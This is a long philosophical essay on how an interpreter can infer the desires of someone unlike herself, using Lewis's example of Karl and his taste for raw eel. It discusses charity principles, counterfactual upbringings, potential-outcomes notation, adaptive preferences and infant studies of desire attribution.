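What an interpreter would have wanted after living Karl's life is different from what it would be reasonable to want after living it. Lewis combined the two in 1974, when he told the interpreter to attribute errors that she "would have made, or should have made" with Karl's evidence and training. Dennett later treated them as competing approaches. *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, by Fodor and Lepore, quotes his summary from 1987. Under what he calls a Projective Principle, the interpreter attributes the attitudes she supposes she would have in Karl's circumstances, which requires a prediction about herself. Under a Normative Principle, she attributes the attitudes he ought to have, which requires a judgement about reasons, though philosophers can disagree about whether calling a desire reasonable means calling it good.

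Usually it makes no difference which principle she follows. If Karl has had a toothache for a week, she would want to see a dentist if she were in his place, and it would be reasonable to want that. The two principles lead to different conclusions when Karl's life has changed his desires without giving him reasons for the new ones, or when he has responded to his life better than she would have.

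Indoctrination is an example of the first kind. Suppose Karl grew up in a sect whose leader told the children every day that nothing mattered except the leader's glory. At thirty, Karl works unpaid for that glory and seems to want it for its own sake. Most of the other children turned out the same way, and the interpreter has no reason to think she would have resisted. If she asks what she would have wanted in his place, she can accept Karl's desire at face value. If she asks what would be reasonable to want, she will probably look for another motive, such as fear of punishment, because hearing a slogan every day is no reason to value what it praises. That explanation would be wrong if Karl kept up the work after the leader had died and the sect had broken up. The two principles would agree if the sect had changed only Karl's beliefs, for example by convincing him that the leader could cure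 the sick, because anyone who believed that would have good reason to help the leader.

The other principle can work better when the person has gone hungry for a long time. After two winters with very little food, Karl gives half his bread to his sister. The interpreter suspects that she herself would have cared only about food by then. If she judges Karl by what she would have wanted, she will look for a selfish motive, such as a hope that his sister will lend him her blanket. The other principle lets her accept the obvious explanation, that Karl loves his sister, because it is reasonable to go on loving a sister through a famine.

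Years later, Karl has a full larder but still can't bear to throw away a crust. The interpreter thinks she would be the same in his place. His desire is reasonable if that means understandable after a childhood like his, but not if it means justified by his present circumstances. Lewis's phrase about the life someone has lived suggests the first, more lenient sense, in which the two principles lead to the same conclusion about the crust.

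Suppose instead that Karl falls off a ladder, hits his head and stops looking forward to his daughter's visits. The fall gave him no reason to care less about the visits, so an interpreter who expects people's desires to be reasonable will assume that he still wants his daughter to come, and that he is tired or has mixed up the days. If the interpreter asks how the same injury would have affected her, she can accept that Karl no longer wants the visits.

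That case also raises the question of how much of Karl's situation she should imagine sharing. A blow to the head is neither evidence nor training in the usual sense, so if she imagines having had Karl's injury, she could just as well imagine having been born with his palate. But if she imagines having his whole body and his whole past, she is imagining being Karl, and she can conclude from the principle only that Karl wants what Karl wants. If she leaves out the palate, she will misjudge a Karl who has loved eel from birth. To use her own case as a guide, she also has to assume that the same history would produce the same desires in both of them.

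Fodor and Lepore raise another difficulty for projection. A three-year-old who hears his father talk about the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths may well think that his father has beliefs about it that he couldn't understand or express himself. But if attributing a belief means saying that someone is in the state that would normally make the child say a certain thing, this sensible thought contradicts itself. The same problem arises for desire. An interpreter can suspect that Karl wants something she has no conception of, and she may be right.

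This is a good objection to the view that attributing a desire just is projecting one's own states onto someone else. It is less damaging to projection as a way of finding out what Karl wants, because the interpreter can begin by asking what she would want in his place and still admit that the method will miss some of his desires.

### Recognising a cruel person

If the interpreter has to presume that Karl wants what he ought to want, it may seem that she could never find out he is cruel. Suppose he twists his little brother's arm whenever they are alone. She could say that he doesn't realise it hurts, or that he wants to toughen the boy up.

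Lewis can reply that evidence can override the presumption, and that fit with behaviour comes first. Karl twists harder when his brother cries, so he seems to know that it hurts. He stops when he hears footsteps on the stairs. When someone offers the brother wrestling lessons, which would toughen him far more, Karl isn't interested. If the kind interpretations were right, Karl would have behaved differently, so the interpreter has to drop or amend them. This reply is weaker on the account in Lewis's 1974 paper, where the interpreter had to balance her principles when she couldn't satisfy them all. A kind enough interpretation might then have made up for a rather poor fit.

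But putting fit first doesn't settle the matter, since the interpreter can amend a kind interpretation to fit anything Karl does. She might say that Karl wants to save his brother's soul and believes that only secret pain inflicted by a brother can save it. That explains the footsteps and the wrestling lessons without giving Karl a bad desire. She can resist this interpretation because Lewis's presumptions cover beliefs as well as desires. Unless somebody taught Karl this doctrine, nothing in his life would have led an ordinary learner to believe it. She must then attribute either an unpleasant desire or a ridiculous belief to him, and spite is common enough that most people would choose the desire. If Karl's parents did teach him the doctrine, the kinder interpretation may be correct.

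Lewis never said how to weigh a bad desire against an absurd belief, so the reply depends partly on the interpreter's judgement. It also depends on which form of the principle of humanity she uses. If she asks what she would have wanted, she may remember twisting someone's arm herself, and she will easily recognise spite. She will find it harder if she looks only for desires worth having, or if she has forgotten what she was like as a child.

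Fodor and Lepore argue that even if beliefs had to be mostly true by definition, people might instead have "shmeliefs", which work exactly like beliefs but needn't be mostly true. The same reply applies to the claim that having desires means wanting mostly good things. If a thoroughly cruel Karl has no desires by definition, something else makes him twist his brother's arm, and the interpreter still needs to find out what it is.

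Other defenders of charity say that people owe it to each other. In *Interpretation under Oppression*, Flowerree discusses a neighbour who throws a party with $50,000 worth of fireworks. He may love the neighbourhood, want to show off his wealth, or want to terrorize the narrator's dog. Ordinary morality favours one of the milder explanations, although it isn't always obvious which is mildest. Thomas Aquinas argued that we should think people good unless we have clear signs of wickedness, because punishing the innocent is worse than failing to punish the guilty. He accepted that this policy would lead to mistakes.

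Aquinas's argument is about how to treat Karl, so it gives no reason to think that the kinder interpretation is more likely to be true. Flowerree also objects that charity can be unjust to third parties when some people hold power over others. Karl's little brother is one such third party. Even if the interpreter would eventually recognise cruelty, the boy must endure it while she waits for more evidence.

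### Piper's criticism

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper argues that Lewis's method replaces Karl's viewpoint with the interpreter's. Piper calls asking what we would believe and desire in Karl's place "the fiction of cultural appropriation". Supposing that he is basically just like us, apart from superficial differences in life history, background or appearance, leaves out the real differences between his motives and ours. Those differences made it important to interpret him in the first place, and leaving them out makes his motives even harder to discover. Piper grants that this comforting assumption is a well-meant antidote to xenophobia.

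Piper doubts that people share many basic values. *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, a chapter of the same book, questions whether Charity holds even between neighbouring voting districts. Piper adds that xenophobia is common everywhere, and suggests that the principle mainly suits small, insulated communities, where people don't have to avoid politics, religion and sex to appear to understand one another. Piper also argues that if an interpreter defined shared values loosely enough to cover everyone, there would be no point in stating the principle. The trick of saying that Karl and the interpreter both want "food they enjoy" supports this argument.

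The evidence about voters and xenophobia is less convincing. Neighbours who vote for different parties may both want safe streets but disagree about how to get them. People who hate foreigners may believe false things about them, and two groups can fight over a valley because they both want it. Some political disagreements surely come from different basic values, but the existence of disagreement doesn't show how many do.

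Dennett's work contains an argument on the other side. In a passage quoted by Fodor and Lepore, he imagines finding living things on a distant planet and says that if they evolved by natural selection, we can expect them to respond appropriately to at least the more common events around them. He used this to argue that creatures mostly have true beliefs. Fodor and Lepore think the argument would equally support the claim that creatures mostly desire what would be good for them. They reject it in both cases, partly because natural selection can leave creatures with parts that have no survival value. They also object that an evolutionary history could at best show that the claim happens to be true, whereas Dennett needed it to be true of anything that has beliefs and desires. An interpreter making a first guess needs only a claim that happens to be true. But even then, she could conclude at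 most that Karl probably wants food and safety, which leaves nearly all the desires she is curious about unexplained.

Piper has a more technical objection to Lewis's talk of common intrinsic values. Piper says that if all value comes from what individuals happen to desire, then nothing has intrinsic value, because a thing would have to give itself that value. But Lewis only needs people to want some of the same things for their own sake. Two people can both want relief from pain in this way, whether or not relief would be valuable if nobody wanted it. So the objection is mostly to the word "intrinsic", which Lewis's principle could do without.

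Piper also argues that, to apply Lewis's principles consistently, the interpreter has to see her own behaviour as always serving her desires, even when it looks irrational. If she eats a third slice of cake after promising herself to stop at two, she must suppose that some desire she didn't know about made this the best choice. Her own basic values then become almost as obscure as Karl's, though she was supposed to use them to understand him. On Elliott's account of Lewis, however, common sense expects people to be roughly, not perfectly, rational, so the interpreter can put the third slice down to weakness.

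The main charge, that Lewis replaces Karl's viewpoint with the interpreter's, is only partly fair. In the bedroom window case, the interpreter uses Karl's evidence to work out his beliefs, and she concludes that he wants something she doesn't. She relies on her own viewpoint only in assuming that he shares her basic values, which he happens to do. In the eel case, she makes the same assumption and is wrong, and following Lewis's principle would not reveal the mistake to her.

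Lewis anticipated the complaint that the interpreter is relying on her own opinion of what Karl ought to want, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a good answer if she has to decide what Karl ought to want, since she can hardly use standards she rejects. But if she is trying to find out what he does want, the answer is poor, because she can use facts about other people's tastes without sharing those tastes. If most people from Karl's marsh eat raw eel for pleasure, that is a much better guide to what Karl wants than her own dislike of it.

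## What an unusual person would have wanted after a different life

Other people from Karl's marsh are a good guide to his tastes only if growing up there affected him as it affected them. To check that, the interpreter would need to know what Karl would have wanted if he had grown up somewhere else. This matters on Lewis's theory because having certain basic values is partly a matter of how one would have acted after a different life.

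### Lives that change beliefs and lives that change desires

Lewis wrote in 1980, in a passage Elliott quotes, that you have certain starting beliefs and basic values if they make sense of how you are disposed to act and would also make sense of what you would have done if different experiences had changed your beliefs.

This works well for lives that differ only in evidence. If Karl had read a book about eels and joints at twelve, he would have different beliefs now, and an interpreter who had his values right could work out what he would be eating. But a different childhood would also have given him different tastes. Suppose he learned to like raw eel by eating it every Sunday. The taste is now worth 6 to him. Without those Sunday meals it would have been worth −2, as it is to the interpreter, and he would have left the eel on the plate even if his beliefs about it had been the same.

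If the interpreter also applied Lewis's condition to that life, she would have to reject the interpretation on which Karl likes eel, because that interpretation predicts that he would have eaten eel there. Karl would then count as not liking eel because he had to learn to like it, which is an odd reason. Lewis avoided this result only by leaving such lives out of his model, which varies Karl's evidence but not his training.

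An obvious repair is to let Karl's utilities depend on his training, so that U(h) stands for his basic desires after life h. The interpreter then compares what he would have done after h with U(h), and a learned taste no longer causes trouble. But the repair also removes much of the evidence about what Karl wants now. In the original model, his behaviour after other lives was part of that evidence, because a single set of utilities had to cover all of them. If each kind of training can have its own utilities, his behaviour after an inland childhood shows only what he would have wanted after that childhood, and the interpreter needs something else to connect this to what he wants now.

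The interpreter also has to separate evidence from training, though the same meal can provide both. When Karl first tried eel at four, he learned what it tasted like. By the three hundredth Sunday, it tasted better to him. One test is whether a desire survives the discovery that the evidence behind it was false. Suppose Karl's mother told him every Sunday that eel had kept his grandfather alive to ninety, and at thirty he learns that his grandfather died at forty-one. If he then loses interest in eel, the Sundays had made him want it by changing his beliefs. If he keeps eating it, either the Sundays changed what he wants for its own sake or he wanted eel all along.

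### Three Karls who eat the same lunch

Suppose Karl does keep eating raw eel. His parents were among the few on the marsh who served it every Sunday, and his two aunts pulled faces whenever it appeared. The interpreter grew up inland. Her parents never served raw eel, and every adult she knew pulled faces at the mention of it, but each child had to try a piece once a year at the fish fair. At least three histories could explain why eel is worth 6 to Karl.

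- Trained Karl got the taste from the Sundays, as most children would have. If he had grown up inland, he would dislike eel as much as the interpreter does.
- Inborn Karl liked the first mouthful, and would have liked it anywhere.
- Contrary Karl reacts to adults' faces as few children do. Most children who see an adult grimace at a food learn to avoid it, but he wants it more. Two grimacing aunts were enough to make him like eel, and a whole town would have made him adore it.

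| | Value of eel after the marsh | Value of eel after growing up inland | Difference the marsh made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Karl | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| Inborn Karl | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Contrary Karl | 6 | 12 | −6 |

The interpreter can't tell the three apart by offering lunch, because all three choose eel over bread worth 3 to them and would choose a pie worth 7 over the eel. They differ only in what Karl would have wanted after a different childhood.

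Statisticians have a notation for this. Jerzy Neyman introduced it in 1923 for experiments on crops, and Donald Rubin extended it in the 1970s to studies without an experiment. Write D(Karl, marsh) for the value of eel to Karl after growing up on the marsh, and D(Karl, inland) for its value to him after growing up inland. These are his potential outcomes. The effect of the marsh on Karl is

D(Karl, marsh) − D(Karl, inland)

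The interpreter can observe at most the first term. Nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same person, which the statistician Paul Holland in 1986 called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

When an interpreter asks what she would have wanted in Karl's place, she estimates D(interpreter, marsh), which nobody has observed either, and uses it as a guess at D(Karl, marsh). That guess is good only if the marsh would have affected them both in the same way.

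### What other people's childhoods show

Suppose Karl has a cousin whom an inland family adopted at birth, and the cousin can't stand eel. So D(cousin, inland) is −2. The interpreter may conclude that Karl would have disliked eel too if he had grown up inland, and that he must be trained Karl. But this assumes that

D(Karl, inland) = D(cousin, inland)

This equation is false for both inborn Karl and contrary Karl. The cousin is evidence against either version of Karl only to the extent that the interpreter already thinks Karl responds to upbringing as his cousin does.

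She has reason to doubt that, because Karl is unusual. Suppose his two brothers sat through the same Sundays and dislike eel. The same childhood then affected Karl and his brothers differently, so she can't simply assume that another childhood would have affected them alike. If both brothers had come to love eel, the case for trained Karl would be much stronger. The more unusual Karl is, the less she can learn about him from other people's lives.

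Better data would help, but how much depends on the results. Imagine that a children's home placed 20,000 babies at random, half with families that served raw eel on Sundays and half with families that didn't. Of the 10,000 children in the families that served eel, 2,000 grew up to like it, compared with only 200 in the other families. Because placement was random, about 200 of the children in the families that served eel would have liked it anyway. Even if all 200 are among the 2,000 who do like it, the other 1,800 would not have liked it if they had grown up in the other families. If the interpreter knows only that Karl is one of the 2,000, she can be at least 90 per cent confident that he likes eel because of his upbringing.

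Suppose that only ten children in each group grew up to like eel. The ten in the Sunday families might have liked it anywhere. Or each might have come to like it only because of a rare reaction to something in a Sunday family, while a different ten would have come to like it in the other families. The home's records would look the same in both cases. The Sundays made no difference on average, but they could still have determined whether Karl likes eel. A larger study would give the interpreter a more exact average but wouldn't help her distinguish the two cases.

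An identical twin adopted inland would be the best comparison, because he would at least share Karl's inborn constitution. Most unusual people don't have such a twin, but if Karl had one who disliked eel, Karl's own taste for it would look unlikely to be inborn.

The interpreter can also experiment on Karl. She could serve him something new, such as sea cucumber, and look disgusted. Contrary Karl should ask for more. If Karl has a peculiar palate, he may like other foods that share some chemical with eel, regardless of how anyone else reacts. A diary in which his mother noted that he spat out his first mouthful would count against inborn Karl. These tests don't require Karl to resemble other people, but they assume that he reacts to sea cucumber at forty as he reacted to eel at four.

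### Karl's kind

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis also used facts about other people to determine what mental state a person is in. He imagined a madman whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach brings it on, and it makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't mind it at all. Lewis held that the man is still in pain, because he is in the inner state that plays the role of pain in most human beings. Lewis also imagined a Martian whose pain is the inflation of small cavities in his feet. The Martian is in pain because that state plays the role of pain in Martians.

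Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, extended this to beliefs and desires, and compared an unusual Karl to a defective calculator. The scheme for interpreting Karl's kind assigns beliefs and desires to total physical states, and it has to cover people as they might have been as well as they are.

Suppose that an inland childhood would have left Karl's brain in a state that leads most people to refuse eel. On Lewis's view, an inland Karl would then have disliked eel, even if he had kept asking for second helpings. The scheme converts his brain state into a desire, but the interpreter can't use it to work out which brain state an inland childhood would have produced, and the three accounts of Karl differ on exactly that. The scheme has to cover Karl as he might have been, so what he would have done after an inland childhood is part of the data for choosing it.

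The appeal to kinds also needs a decision about which kind Karl belongs to. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, sets out the four considerations that Lewis gave in 1980 for choosing the right population for a person:

1. it is the human population;
2. the person belongs to it;
3. the person is not exceptional in it;
4. it is a natural kind, meaning roughly a grouping that nature makes, like a species.

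Lewis gave little guidance on how to weigh the tests for choosing a population, and Alward reads him as treating them as roughly equal. On that reading, humankind is clearly the better population for the madman, since it fails only the third test, while the population of people who are mad in his way passes only the second and third.

For some unusual people, two candidate kinds pass the same number of tests. Suppose Karl is in a brain state that makes most people reach for eel, but he has a rare inherited condition, and in people with that condition the same state makes them push the plate away, as Karl does. He likes eel if his kind is humankind, but dislikes it if his kind is the people with his condition. Humankind passes the first, second and fourth tests, and the people with his condition pass the second, third and fourth if the condition is a natural kind.

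Alward finds a three-way tie in one of Lewis's own cases, a mad Martian. Humankind passes the first and fourth tests, Martians pass the second and fourth, and mad Martians pass the second and third. Weighting the tests differently doesn't obviously help. Suppose humans belong to a wider natural group of species, and in most of those species the state that is pain in humans plays the role it plays in the madman. To classify the madman as in pain, the theory has to give more weight to a population's being human than to his being unexceptional in it. But the order has to be reversed for an intelligent robot, whose fellow robots are not a natural kind. Alward suspects the view may be beyond saving. The philosopher Michael Raven is more hopeful in an abstract reposted in Improbable Research's *Raven* (2014). He calls Lewis's theory "infamous but neglected" and offers a new version that he says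 is immune to the most prominent objections.

Lewis accepted that hard cases might have no answer. If different choices of kind lead to conflicting schemes, he wrote, Karl's desires are to that extent indeterminate. One can then credit Karl only with the desires on which the schemes agree, or "more daringly" with every desire that any of them assigns. For the Karl with the inherited condition, the first option leaves no truth about whether he likes eel and the second implies that he both likes and dislikes it, so neither is much use to the cook.

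Even once Karl's kind is settled, his desires may remain open. Elliott shows this in *Of Mice and Madmen* with six imaginary mice, each with five neurons of type a or type b. The three mice with mostly a-neurons behave one way, and the three with mostly b-neurons behave another. A theory of mouse psychology contains two mental states, each of which typically leads to one of these kinds of behaviour. The natural scheme assigns one state to the first three mice and the other state to the rest. But if "typically" allows one exception for each state, the interpreter can swap any mouse in the first group with any mouse in the second, and the theory will still be true. So there is no fact about which state any of the mice is in.

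With billions of people, one swap makes even less difference to what is typical. An interpreter could count Karl's state as a dislike of eel, count some other person's as a liking for it, and leave every generalisation about humankind intact. Elliott thinks this calls for repairing Lewis's approach rather than abandoning it. One remedy is to prefer schemes with fewer exceptions, but he thinks this causes more problems than it solves. It would also reward an interpreter for explaining away the exceptions, which is a drawback for unusual people. The other remedy is to prefer natural groupings of physical states. "Mostly a-neurons" is more natural than "mostly a-neurons, except in mouse three, or else being mouse six". This would protect Karl from arbitrary swaps, although Elliott sees difficulties with it too.

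A desire that only one person has ever had causes a different problem. Suppose only Karl has ever wanted the smell of wet slate for its own sake. Then there is no actual majority to show what his brain state typically does. Elliott argues that Lewis's population has to include merely possible people partly because people have had only a tiny fraction of the desires they could have had, and a good scheme must cover the rest. But Lewis wanted to include possible people only so far as this didn't make the actual majority exceptional. Someone therefore has to decide which possible people are similar enough to actual people to count, and for a desire like Karl's that decision may determine what his brain state means.

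### One law for everybody

A general law of how lives produce desires would seem to do better than a comparison with Karl's cousin. The economist John Harsanyi thought that there must be one. From the 1950s on, he argued that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so that if two people want different things, some difference in their causes explains it, such as their inheritance or upbringing. In effect, he proposed that a single function F gives the value of any situation to any person:

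value of A to Karl = F(A, Karl's causes)

To compare how well off different people are, Harsanyi asked people to consider extended preferences, which are preferences about being in someone's situation with that person's tastes. For example, someone might prefer being Karl, who eats eel and likes it, to being the interpreter, who eats bread and likes it. If everyone's extended preferences were fundamentally the same, they would provide a common scale.

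An interpreter who knew F could substitute an inland upbringing for Karl's actual one, keep his inborn constitution the same, and work out D(Karl, inland). But she couldn't tell which of the three Karls she had met just from knowing that such a law exists, because all three could obey it. Trained Karl and inborn Karl would have different constitutions, so she would need to know both F and Karl's constitution to tell which he was.

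In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker suggested that economists treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, and explain differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and past experience. In their best-known example, people listen to music for the appreciation it gives them, and an hour of listening gives more appreciation to someone with more musical experience. People who have heard a lot of good music therefore listen more, even though their underlying tastes haven't changed.

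In Karl's case, this means he and the interpreter both want enjoyment from food, and his three hundred Sundays have made him better at getting it from eel. This account makes predictions, so it is more than a change of words. If the interpreter ate eel every Sunday, she should get better at enjoying it too, and she would have more reason to start at twenty than at eighty because she would have longer to benefit. Stigler and Becker admitted that they couldn't prove tastes are the same, and asked readers to judge the assumption by what it could explain.

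This explanation works well for trained Karl. But inborn Karl enjoyed his first mouthful of eel, so the interpreter would have to say that he was born with a stock of eel experience, or with an unusual talent for turning eel into enjoyment. If she allows each person their own talent for enjoying particular foods, she is accepting that people differ in taste and merely calling the difference a talent.

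John Broome criticised Harsanyi's argument for shared extended preferences in *A Cause of Preference Is Not an Object of Preference* (1993), whose title is his main point. On this argument, roughly, Karl prefers eel and the interpreter prefers bread because they had different childhoods. If each of them instead compares eating eel after a marsh childhood with eating bread after an inland one, the cause of their disagreement is part of the options, so they should agree.

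Broome replied that they needn't. Karl may prefer the life of a marsh child who eats eel, and the interpreter the life of an inland child who eats bread, and each may do so because of the childhood they actually had. Both preferences can follow from one law:

- anyone with a marsh childhood prefers the marsh life with eel;
- anyone with an inland childhood prefers the inland life with bread.

Describing a childhood as part of an option doesn't stop Karl's real childhood from influencing how he ranks the options. The interpreter could add the causes of this new disagreement to the options too, but she and Karl would still compare the longer descriptions using their actual preferences.

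Broome's objection seems right, and it affects Lewis's interpreter too. Even if psychologists found a single law relating upbringing to desire, she couldn't infer from it that she and Karl share a system of basic values. She could still use the law to predict what he would have wanted after a life inland, because she would only need to know what causes his desires, not what he thinks of them.

### A law that fits everyone

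Whether such a law has any content depends on how much detail it may use. Suppose the interpreter may describe lives as fully as she likes. Karl was born on a Tuesday above a bakery, had measles in the year of the flood, and once found a coin inside an eel. No two people have the same complete history, so she can make a list. Next to Karl's history she writes "likes eel", next to her own "dislikes eel", and so on for everyone who has ever lived. In symbols, if all the histories h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are different, then for any desires d₁, d₂, d₃ at all there is a function F with

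F(h₁) = d₁, F(h₂) = d₂, F(h₃) = d₃ …

This list is a law that maps every person's history to their desires without exception, and there would have been such a list whatever people had wanted. It doesn't help her work out what Karl would have wanted if he had grown up inland. Nobody has had that history, so it isn't on the list, and she can pair it with any desire without contradicting any fact.

A law can cover lives that nobody has led only if it describes histories coarsely enough for different people to share a description, such as "ate raw eel weekly from four to ten". Psychologists could then find the law in one group and test it in another. But Karl's brothers also fit that description, and they dislike eel. The interpreter can reply that the law holds for most people, but that tells her little about an exception. Or she can add something about Karl that his brothers lack. She can test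 this addition on other people if they share it, as some might share an unusual density of taste buds, but if only Karl has it, she is again listing cases rather than stating a law.

Chance may also play a part. If two babies with the same constitution and upbringing could grow up with different tastes, D(Karl, inland) would have a probability for each possible value instead of one definite value.

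### Which other life?

"If Karl had grown up inland" also covers many different lives. The interpreter's parents might have adopted him at birth, or his own parents might have moved inland when he was four and kept serving eel every Sunday. Trained Karl would have disliked eel in the first life and liked it in the second. Statisticians who use potential outcomes usually assume that a treatment doesn't come in different versions with different effects, which is much more reasonable for a pill than for a childhood.

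Under Lewis's own theory of such statements, in *Counterfactuals* (1973), the interpreter considers the possible worlds most like the actual one in which Karl grew up inland. Lewis thought that similarity between worlds was vague and that context settled much of it. A world in which Karl's parents moved house and took the eel barrel with them is arguably more like the actual world than one in which strangers raised him. If so, trained Karl would have liked eel inland after all, and the interpreter would have learned nothing about what effect the Sundays had.

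She can often decide which life to compare by considering what she wants to know. To find out whether the Sundays gave Karl the taste, she should keep the marsh, the parents and the aunts, and take away only the eel. To find out whether living among people who despise eel would have put him off it, she should keep the Sundays and change the neighbours. Contrary Karl shows that these questions can have very different answers. An interpreter who knew all the physics could calculate either answer, but only after somebody had specified the life.

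### Lives that people call normal

Choosing which different life to imagine for Karl is harder when the question is what he would "really" have wanted. People ask this when they suspect that a bad life has shaped someone's desires, and they then compare that person's actual life with a normal or undistorted one.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that adjust, without the person's awareness, to what the person can get. He distinguished them from desires that people deliberately train themselves to have or to lose. Because Elster described a psychological mechanism, his account seems to offer a way to choose the comparison life without judging what is good for anyone. For the fox, it would be a life in which he could reach the grapes,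 and the test would be whether he still thought they were sour.

But every life has limits, and everyone's desires have adjusted to some of them. Karl stopped wanting to fly when he was about seven. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum pointed out that giving up an impossible wish like this can be healthy. Nobody thinks that a Karl with wings would show what the real Karl wants. Restricting the comparison to possible lives doesn't help much, because too many lives are possible. Suppose that Karl's family couldn't afford to send him to school and he now has no wish to read. He might have gone to the village school, had a private tutor in Sanskrit, or grown up on a yacht. Anyone who says that the village school life shows his undistorted desires needs a reason for picking it, and the natural reason is that children are owed schooling but not a life on a yacht.

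Jayamma, one of the women Nussbaum wrote about, had carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The men there were better paid, and only they could move up to more skilled work. Jayamma seems to have accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum openly judged such acceptance against a list of central capabilities that she thought every person should have, including health, bodily integrity and control over one's surroundings.

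In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader defined adaptive preferences as those that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that they would probably change in better conditions. She also warned outsiders not to assume that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. A woman who eats last in her household may be making the best bargain open to her, in which case her basic desires may not have changed.

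The desires that worry Nussbaum and Khader are often common in the places where they occur, while Karl's love of eel is rare but does him no harm. So an interpreter can't treat a desire's rarity as a sign that the person's life has distorted it.

She could avoid the value judgement by taking "normal" to mean common. She would find out how often each kind of childhood occurs in a population, and average what Karl would have wanted over all of them:

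average desire = Σ p(h) D(Karl, h)

Here p(h) is the share of people who have had childhood h. Suppose reading would be worth 1 to Karl without schooling and 8 with it. In his own district, where 30 per cent of children go to school, the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1. In the next district, where 80 per cent do, it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.6.

One advantage of this is that two people who disagree about whether children should go to school can still agree on both figures. The interpreter has to choose a district, but she can do so on factual grounds, for example by checking which district's figures best predict the tastes of people she hasn't met. She should also use common childhoods for a first guess about a stranger whose childhood she knows nothing about.

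However, the average can't serve the purpose Nussbaum had for an undistorted life, because where most girls never go to school, the common childhood is the one she objected to. The average also depends on D(Karl, h) for childhoods that Karl never had, so an interpreter who can't tell trained Karl from contrary Karl can't calculate it for eel.

These figures also don't show what Karl wants now. Even if he would have loved books after a few years at the village school, that is a poor reason to give him a novel for his birthday when he is hoping for an eel, though it may be an excellent reason to build a school.

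## How children and adults infer desires they do not share

Babies have to work out what other people want long before they can ask. Most of psychologists' experiments on how they do it give the interpreter an easier problem than Lewis did. The person being interpreted can see what is on offer, and either shows pleasure openly or picks things from a box, so the interpreter hardly has to consider that person's beliefs. But the experiments show how far people use their own desires as a guide to someone else's, and what evidence makes them stop.

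### Broccoli and crackers

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, offered crackers and raw broccoli to 81 infants aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. Of these, 93 per cent preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods. She looked delighted by the crackers and disgusted by the broccoli with half the infants, and did the opposite with the rest. Then she held out her hand, palm up, midway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

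The experimenter did not indicate either bowl with her hand or her words, so the infants had to go by what she had seemed to enjoy. When she had enjoyed the broccoli, 7 of the 8 younger infants who gave her anything gave her crackers, while 18 of the 26 older infants (the 18-month-olds) who did so gave her broccoli. A few infants held out a cracker and then took it back. The 18-month-olds did this only when the experimenter liked crackers too, which suggests that they knew what she wanted but did not want to give it up.

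The evidence about the 14-month-olds is thin. When the experimenter liked broccoli, 81 per cent of them gave her nothing, so the finding that they assume everyone shares their tastes is based on eight infants. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some of those who gave nothing had noticed her odd taste and didn't know what to make of it. The 18-month-olds' success also came mostly from the older half of the group, where 1 in 12 made a mistake when she liked broccoli. In the younger half 7 out of 14 did, which is no better than guessing. Ted Ruffman and colleagues re-examined the task in 2018 and questioned whether it shows that toddlers understand desires as subjective.

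A child might hand over the broccoli because she thinks it is good for this woman to have broccoli and good for herself to have crackers, without thinking about desires as states of a person's mind. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) describe this objection, according to which children under four have only a notion of objective desirability. It is hard to test with snacks because both people can have what they want, so a better test uses desires that conflict, as when two people in the same boat want to land in different places. Rakoczy and colleagues found that three-year-olds could understand incompatible desires, but Schuenemann et al. (2022) still list rival accounts of whether children understand desires as subjective before they understand beliefs that way. The dispute makes little difference to a child choosing Karl's lunch, because she will give him eel if she thinks it is good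 for Karl to have eel.

Some tests for older children tell the child what someone wants, so she doesn't have to infer it. *Language as a Window to the Mind* (2025), a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing children, included an "Uncommon-Desire Task". A child who prefers ice cream to tomato hears about a boy who likes tomato and dislikes ice cream, and has to say which he will pick. Passing this test shows that a child can use an unusual desire to predict behaviour, but not that she could have discovered the desire by watching the boy.

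### When it makes sense to assume that everyone agrees

The 14-month-olds may have been reasoning well from the little they had seen. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared two theories an infant might hold, a simpler one in which everyone has the same preferences and another in which each person has their own. The second can explain anything the first can, but it also allows many patterns of choice that the infant never sees, so it assigns a lower probability to the ones she does see. Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor.

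Suppose an infant thinks that people take the food they like better nine times out of ten. She watches her father choose from three pairs of foods, and each time he takes the one she likes better. If everyone has the same tastes, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If his tastes are independent of hers, and he is equally likely to prefer either food in each pair, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. He then takes broccoli instead of crackers, although she prefers crackers.

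| What the father has done | Probability if tastes are the same | Probability if tastes are his own |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed three times | 0.729 | 0.125 |
| Then took broccoli once | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| Then took broccoli again | 0.007 | 0.051 |

After one helping of broccoli, the infant still has slightly more reason to believe that everyone has the same tastes and her father made a mistake. After two, the theory that people have different tastes is about seven times as probable as the first, assuming she initially considered them equally likely.

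Lucas and colleagues simulated a learner who watches herself, a parent and a sibling choosing food, and found that seeing more choices produced the same kind of shift. But their first simulation also predicted that infants with very little experience would do better than slightly more experienced ones, and Repacholi and Gopnik's results don't show this. The simulation came closer to the data when the learner began 90 per cent sure that everyone has the same tastes. The data cover only two age groups, so the closer fit isn't strong evidence that infants start out that sure.

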